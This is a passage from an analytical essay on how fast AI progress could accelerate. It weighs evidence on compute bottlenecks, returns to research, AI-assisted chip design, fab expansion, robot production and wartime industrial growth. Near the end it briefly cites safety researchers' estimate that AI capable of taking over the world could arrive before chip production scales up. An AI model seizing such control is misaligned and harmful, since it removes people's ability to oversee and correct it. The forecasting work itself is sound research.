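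Davidson also argues that better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so a company can run more experiments on the same chips. Skeptics reply that the useful experiments are those nearly as large as the biggest training runs, and that better algorithms don't increase the number of those a company can run on the same chips. But Davidson notes that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips. The number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has therefore fallen over the past decade, yet algorithms have kept improving.

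Josephson (2025) answers in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the experiments companies now call small may use hundreds of H100s, far more computation than small experiments used a few years ago. His team tested known improvements on a small language model with 165 million parameters. Three improvements that work at any size had a combined effect equal to 3.5 times more computation. He estimates that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, has an effect equal to 10 to 50 times more computation, but only in large models. If the best ideas look useless in small tests, AI researchers will have trouble finding them without large machines.

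Josephson's evidence is suggestive but thin. His team ran no large tests of its own, and nearly all the big gains it identified came from the transformer and its descendants. We can't infer much about the next major invention from a single example.

Davidson's best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0, which would make experiments a serious limit only in the later stages of an explosion. He gives a 10 to 40% chance that software alone raises effective training computation at least 100,000-fold in under a year. Software efficiency has been growing about 3x a year, so a gain that large would take more than ten years at the recent pace. A takeoff could be alarmingly fast with a much smaller gain.

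### What companies' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well computation and researchers can substitute for each other in AI research. Chips have become much cheaper relative to researchers. If companies responded by spending a larger share of their budgets on chips, that would suggest that chips can do some of the researchers' work. The data consist of 27 observations, one per company per year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

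They estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which equals 1 / (1 − ρ). When researchers become 1% more expensive relative to computation, companies use σ% more computation per researcher. A fixed amount of computation limits progress if σ is below 1, but not if it is above 1.

| What researchers need | Estimate of σ | Implication |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | 2.58 | Labor can easily replace computation |
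| Experiments as large as the biggest training runs | −0.10 | Labor can't replace experiments |

A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The estimates disagree because the price of computation fell while the price of a frontier-sized experiment rose. As computation got cheaper, companies bought so much more that it took a growing share of their budgets, as one would expect if computation can easily replace labor. But the largest training runs grew so quickly that an experiment of that size became more expensive relative to a researcher's pay. Companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on such experiments, which suggests that they couldn't do without them.

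Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research computation, so they assumed it was always one-third of the computation used for training. They acknowledge that this assumption keeps the number of frontier-sized experiments constant over time, which could make the second estimate badly wrong. One-third also looks far too low next to the 90% share for experiments at OpenAI. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't bias the results if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

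The high estimate also fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu changed how they calculated the price of computation. The lower figure corresponds to a ρ of about −0.12 and, with equal weights, a ceiling of roughly 300 times today's pace. But 0.89 is not statistically distinguishable from 1, so on this estimate there may be no ceiling.

### Is AI progress already feeding itself?

Another approach is to estimate the returns to research. If doubling the total research effort so far doubles the efficiency of AI software, the returns are 1. If it quadruples efficiency, they are 2. When returns are above 1, each round of improvement comes faster than the last. When they are below 1, progress slows unless people add more researchers or machines.

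Ho and Whitfill's central estimate of the returns to AI research is 1.89 for language models, according to Tadepalli's comparison of published figures. That estimate assumes that research needs only researchers, but computation probably makes up about two-thirds of the input. If the machines stay the same, only the remaining third can grow, which cuts the returns by a factor of three, to about 0.6.

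The cut applies even at ρ = 0, where there is no ceiling. Davidson thinks returns are more than high enough for an explosion in that case, so the two sides would still disagree even if they agreed on the value of ρ.

Tadepalli's own model, published in October 2026, separates two kinds of improvement. AI has to become able to do more research tasks, or the tasks left to people will slow the whole process. It also has to get more work out of each chip, or a fixed number of machines will supply too little AI labor. An explosion requires returns above 1 on both. His central estimates are 3.45 for the range of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency.

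Both exceeded 1 in 49% of his simulations, but he warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. His model covers only the computation that runs AI researchers, so it leaves out any shortage of computation for experiments. If such a shortage cut the efficiency returns by a factor of three, as in Ho and Whitfill's calculation, the top of his 95% interval would fall from 2.52 to 0.84, and almost none of the simulations would produce an explosion.

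Cunningham and colleagues used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests, to test whether progress was already sustaining itself. They estimate that making software about 15% more efficient raises a model's score by one point. If the returns to research are 1, each one-point gain must therefore make research at least 15% more productive for progress to sustain itself.

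The actual figure seems to be lower. Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's models gained 16 points. Over roughly the same period, AI went from perhaps not helping Anthropic's engineers at all to making them four times as productive, by their own account. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated the effect, which would make the true figure lower still.

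But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight points, the rate over those points would be 19% per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues also think the effect is growing, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Other evidence from 2026 suggests that AI is contributing more to research. Anthropic compared its Claude models with human researchers on research decisions. Claude Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64% of the time in April, up from 50% for models released in 2025. In July, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computation used to run AI programmers had grown 100-fold in six months. If experiments were the only limit on its research, OpenAI would have little reason to use that computation for AI programmers. The share probably started very small, though, and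 we don't know how large it is now.

Even if progress can't sustain itself, it could still speed up greatly for a while. With ρ = −0.2, a thousandfold increase in research labor would make software progress ten times faster at first. Three months at that pace would bring two and a half years of progress at the old pace. Progress would then slow as good ideas became harder to find. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* also assumes a slowdown as software approaches its efficiency limits.

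Such a burst might be limited to a few kinds of work. AI can improve most quickly at tasks whose results are easy to check, such as making code run faster. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a program running at 50% of its possible efficiency can at most double its speed. Such gains would soon run out, and the whole effort would then slow unless AI also improved the harder parts of research.

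### What takeoff models assumed about hardware

Davidson's earlier model for Open Philanthropy, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), let hardware and software improve together. In his central estimate, an AI that could do all cognitive work would need about 10,000 times more effective training computation than one that could do a fifth of that work. He expected developers to close that gap in about three years.

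The computing power of the largest AI supercomputer has been growing 3.3x a year and software efficiency about 3x, so together they raise effective computation about tenfold a year. At that rate, a 10,000-fold increase would take four years, with hardware contributing about half. Without new machines, the same increase would take more than eight years at today's pace of software progress, or ten months if AI made that progress ten times faster and sustained that pace.

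*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, relies much more on software. The speedup in its takeoff comes mainly from AI systems doing AI research. In the accompanying compute forecast, the world's stock of AI chips grows only 2.25x a year, from about 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027.

On that path, the world would have had about 39 million H100e at the end of November 2026, close to the current estimate of roughly 40 million. If the stock now grows 2.5x a year, it will reach 100 million in late 2027, almost exactly as forecast.

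## Could AI itself shorten these waits?

AI could raise chip output a little within a year by helping existing fabs run better, and could get more computing power from each wafer within about two years. It can't do much to speed up the physical work of building new fabs until robots can do it. An economy run by AI and robots might eventually double its output every year, but the first doubling would probably take several years.

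### How soon AI could raise output

AI can improve chip technology, so that each wafer provides more computing power, or increase chip production, so that factories turn out more good wafers. Better chip designs improve the technology, and existing factories can make them. Production rises when existing factories run better or companies build new ones faster.

| Gain | What AI could speed up | What would still take time | Wait before data centers benefit |
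|---|---|---|---|
| Better chip designs | Designing and checking circuits | Making samples, fixing them and ramping up production | 1 to 2 years after the design is finished |
| Better-run plants | Tracing defects, scheduling machines | Test wafers, packaging, installation | 7 months or more |
| New plants | Planning, permit applications, start-up | Construction and chipmaking machines | 2 years or more |

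These waits are rough estimates. Seven months is the usual time from a wafer entering the fab to a chip in use, and the estimate for new designs is based on OpenAI's first chip.

### What AI has done in chip design

The biggest time saving with a clear baseline comes from Nvidia. Each time it moves to a new manufacturing process, the company has to redraw 2,500 to 3,000 standard cells, the small circuits reused throughout a chip. In PC Gamer's *Not that we should be at all surprised*, Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, says this used to take eight people about ten months. A program called NVCell now does it overnight on one graphics chip. SlashGear's *Nvidia Claims AI Made This 10-Month Job Accomplishable In One Night* (2026) adds that, according to Dally, NVCell's cells are better than the engineers' and another AI tool finds designs 20 to 30% better than human ones.

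These are Nvidia's claims about its own tools. Even if they are right, saving ten months on one task doesn't bring the finished chip forward by ten months, because other teams are working on the rest of it at the same time. Dally thinks AI is still a long way from designing a processor without people, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says AI cuts 10-month, eight-engineer GPU design task to overnight job*.

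Checking a design also takes a lot of computation, because engineers have to simulate the circuit. An engineer who thinks faster still has to wait for the simulation to finish. *Nvidia Accelerates Chip Engineering With AI Agents* (Burt, 2026) reports that simulation, checking and layout can take years. In Nvidia's early tests, two common design programs ran 1.5 times as fast on its new Vera processor as on an AMD system. Nvidia is using Vera to help design Rosa, Vera's successor, which is due in 2028, so data centers won't benefit from that work for about two years.

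OpenAI's Jalapeño, an inference chip developed with Broadcom, is the best-known case of AI helping to develop a whole chip. OpenAI (2026) says the project took nine months from initial design to tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory, and that its own models sped up "parts" of the work. The company believes no advanced chip of this kind has been developed faster.

The nine months leave out the early part of the project, since they start with the first code describing the chip's logic, according to ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, count about 16 months from hiring the first team members in mid-2024 to tape-out in November 2025, which they still call extremely fast.

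Nobody outside OpenAI and Broadcom knows how much of the speed came from AI. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* notes that the companies haven't made clear how much they used AI. Shan and colleagues think it did help, but they also credit a large budget, practical design choices and a very good team. There is no similar project done without AI to compare it with.

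OpenAI told Shan and colleagues that AI assistance cut the area of two kinds of calculating circuit by 8% and 10%. If those circuits filled the whole die, a wafer would hold at most 11% more dies (1 / 0.9). They share the die with other circuits, so the real gain must be smaller. As long as high-bandwidth memory is the scarcest part, extra dies wouldn't lead to more finished chips.

A design that does more with each unit of memory or electricity is much more useful, and Jalapeño seems to be one. OpenAI reports that at peak throughput it did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much AI work per watt as the systems it was compared with. Shan and colleagues watched some of the tests in OpenAI's lab, but OpenAI supplied the numbers, and the tests used a fairly easy workload. They think the fairest comparison is with Nvidia's Rubin, whose published results Jalapeño beat on work per watt and roughly matched on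 cost. This is decent evidence that the chip is good, but it doesn't show how much AI improved it.

Manufacturing has taken much longer than design. The first samples seem to have arrived about six months after tape-out. By August 2026, a revised version with about 25% more performance per watt was being fabricated. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects only a limited number of systems in 2026. Shan and colleagues expect most of the output at the end of 2027.

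From mid-2024 to the end of 2027 is about 41 months, of which 16 came before tape-out. If AI had made those 16 months ten times faster, the whole project would still have taken about 27 months:

16 / 10 + 25 ≈ 27

Programming a finished chip is much quicker. The Jalapeño chip's output at some settings more than doubled in under two weeks, with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, writing much of the software.

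AI agents can also take some simple chips from a description to a layout. In *Design Conductor*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) gave their agent a 219-word specification for a processor. Twelve hours later, the agent had a layout ready for manufacturing, for a processor with performance similar to a 2011 Intel Celeron. The layout measures 70 by 70 micrometers, while the main die of a large AI chip has more than 100,000 times that area.

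The follow-up, *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026), reports that the agent designed a more complex chip, one for running AI models, in 80 hours. The first agent had struggled with the overall structure of a chip and with signal timing, and it needed very precise instructions. The developers have made quick progress, but they ran the tests themselves. A layout that works in simulation still has to be made in a fab before anyone knows whether the chip works.

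### Getting more from existing fabs

Chipmakers closely guard their yield data, so outsiders can't easily measure how much AI has raised yields. But the possible gain is limited, because yields can't exceed 100%.

Suppose 70% of a fab's dies work. If AI helps engineers find the causes of defects and raise the share to 85%, the fab will produce 21% more good dies from the same wafers. Going from 85% to 100% would add another 18%. Packaging offers even less to gain because failures there are already rare.

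Better scheduling can't add much either. Patel's calculation for EUV machines assumes that they already run 90% of the time, so running them nonstop would produce only 11% more. AI could also help them process wafers faster, but some layers need more light.

Engineers have to process wafers to find out whether a fix works. An AI could suggest a hundred fixes in an afternoon, but testing them all would take weeks and tie up machines that could be making chips to sell. Better simulations would reduce the number of tests, but the remaining tests would still be a bottleneck, much like the shortage of computation for experiments in AI research.

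Forethought expects optimization to help factories much less than it helps AI research. Davidson's example is a washing machine factory in which every part of the process is improved. Economists' estimates of how well labor can replace equipment imply that unlimited labor would multiply output by 2 to 100. Estimates over longer periods imply weaker limits, possibly because companies invent new production methods that suit the labor they have.

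Even doubling a modern fab's output in the next two years seems too optimistic. Its most expensive machines are already busy nearly all the time, so extra labor has little idle equipment to use. A gain of 20 to 30% from better yields and scheduling is more plausible, and fabs that already have good yields would gain less.

### How much faster AI could build a fab

The wait for a new fab includes both thinking and physical work, and software can speed up only the thinking directly.

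| Mostly thinking work | Mostly physical work |
|---|---|
| Designing the building and its production process | Pouring concrete and fitting out clean rooms |
| Preparing permit applications | Making mirrors and lasers for EUV machines |
| Planning deliveries and crews | Moving and installing heavy equipment |
| Finding faults during start-up | Processing test wafers |

AI could shorten only part of the wait for permits. It could draft an application in an hour, but a government can still take months to approve it, as developers in Texas found in 2026.

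A simple formula shows how much the physical work matters. If a project takes T months and AI makes a share p of it s times faster, the new time is

T × [(1 − p) + p / s]

Suppose a fab project lasts 36 months and AI could do 60% of it ten times faster. That 60% would shrink from 21.6 months to about 2.2, but the other 14.4 months wouldn't change, so the project would still take about 17 months. If AI did its share instantly, the project would take 14.4 months.

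| Share of the project AI can speed up | Time if that share is 10 times faster | Time if that share is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 26 months | 25 months |
| 60% | 17 months | 14 months |
| 90% | 7 months | 4 months |

Smarter AI would therefore help much less than AI that could do more of the project. The 60% is probably too high for now, because construction takes up much of the time and is mostly physical work. Speeding up planning that happens during construction wouldn't save time either, because that planning isn't holding up the project.

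Even 17 months would be too slow for most purposes over the next two years. Getting the chips into a data center would take another seven months, so a fab started today would add no computing capacity for about two years. It would also need EUV machines, which ASML has mostly promised to other customers.

### An economy that builds its own workers

Robots could speed up the physical work too. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) argues that this would let industry grow far faster than it ever has. Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), assumes AI that can do all the cognitive work people do. He doesn't think today's systems are close to that.

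Binder argues that such an AI could also operate robots, since controlling machinery takes the same skills as difficult remote work. Robots use much the same parts as cars and should cost tens of thousands of dollars each once mass-produced. If a $30,000 robot working day and night replaced a worker who costs $30 an hour, it would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or six weeks.

Building factories that nobody can staff makes little sense today, so people consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces. If factories could build the robots that staff them, owners could put most of the output into more factories and robots. Suppose machines worth $100 produce $80 of new machines a year while $10 of the old ones wear out. If the owner puts each new machine to work at once, the stock grows at a continuous rate of 70% a year and doubles in about a year (ln 2 / 0.7).

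Binder does this calculation in much more detail, using US government tables from 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He finds that a fully automated economy using 2017 methods could double its output about once a year.

| Assumption | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Almost all output goes into growth | About 1 year |
| The same, with construction delays | Well under 2 years |
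| Half of output goes into growth | 20 months |
| No fossil fuels, at today's costs | Closer to 2 years than 1 |

The start would be slower, because robots and the machine tools to build more of them are scarce today. In Binder's model of the transition, overall output takes several years to double. Electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again.

AI computing capacity is already growing faster than Binder's automated economy would, since the installed stock doubles every seven to nine months. But that growth relies partly on better chips and on AI taking a larger share of existing factories' output. The fleet of EUV machines takes about three years to double. If an automated industry could double that fleet every year, chipmaking could grow much faster in the 2030s.

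It's unclear whether Binder's result applies to EUV machines. His tables describe American industry before chipmakers used EUV in mass production, and the companies that matter most are in the Netherlands, Germany, Taiwan and South Korea. He says tables for other advanced economies give similar results, and even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would barely slow economic growth. But if chips are such a small part of the calculation, it can't show how quickly chip production itself would double.

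### Skills, materials and suppliers

Scarce skills are a serious obstacle for chipmaking. Binder replies that people freed from other work could do the tasks that machines can't. If people still had to do one task in 20, the economy could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. This argument works for jobs that most people can learn quickly, but much less well for making EUV mirrors, which depends on a small group of specialists at Zeiss. An AI might learn their skills, but only with access to their workshops and enough practice on real mirrors.

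Materials seem to be less of a problem. Mining is only about 1% of output in Binder's automated economy, so that economy could pay much more for ore and still grow quickly. But cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold, and replacing fossil fuels would slow growth.

In the first few years, the supply of robots would limit how much AI could shorten these waits. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Suppliers make about 3 million of one type a year, and each robot needs six, so current production would support at most 500,000 humanoids a year, even if humanoid makers bought the entire supply.

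Denain and Rivière think that if demand for robots jumped at the end of 2027, factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Binder expects tens of millions within a few years of AI matching people at cognitive work. The estimates differ partly because Denain and Rivière assume people still run the factories and leave out robots that help build more robots.

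A few million robots could speed up data center construction long before they had much effect on chip production. If they could pour concrete and pull cable, companies could build many more sites at once without running short of construction workers.

AI companies might not wait for AI to speed up chip production. Assuming that AI surpasses the best human experts before 2040, Greenblatt and Mallen, two AI safety researchers, estimate about a 60% chance that AI capable of taking over the world will arrive before AI has raised chip production more than tenfold above its trend. One reason is that new fabs take so long to build. Selling AI labor to ASML to speed up production would also reveal how powerful a company's AI was and give the Dutch government a say in what happened next.

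### How fast wartime industry grew

Governments have sometimes made factories expand very quickly. US fighter plane production grew 1.25x a year before mobilization for the Second World War and 2.8x a year during it, according to Denain and Rivière. The table sets each starting level at 100 and applies average growth rates, so it doesn't show actual numbers of planes or machines.

| | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
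|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wartime US fighter planes | 100 | 280 | 784 | 2,195 |
| AI computing capacity sold, recent trend | 100 | 250 | 625 | 1,563 |
| EUV machines in use, if ASML meets its plans | 100 | 125 | 156 | 195 |

Sales of AI computing capacity are already growing almost as fast as fighter plane production did in wartime, but some of that growth comes from more efficient chips. Sales are growing about 1.8x a year when measured by the electricity the chips need.

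Wartime production grew so quickly partly because car factories could switch to military vehicles. Chipmakers can similarly move fabs from phone and PC chips to AI chips, which on Patel's figures could increase AI chip production up to about fourfold. But no car factory can be converted to make EUV mirrors. Chips also require more precision. A fighter with a badly fitted panel could probably still fly, but a chip can fail if its layers are misaligned by more than a few nanometers.

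Synthetic rubber is a closer comparison because the United States had almost no industry to convert. Production grew 4.65x a year, but building the industry took four years even with enormous government funding and wartime urgency. The industry also started near zero, where multiplying output is easiest.

In the cases Denain and Rivière consider most relevant to robots, a sudden jump in demand multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. If the same happened to AI chips, sales of computing capacity would grow 3.5x to 5.5x a year instead of 2.5x. If memory and packaging could somehow keep up, chipmakers would then need the world's entire EUV fleet for AI chips within about 12 to 18 months.
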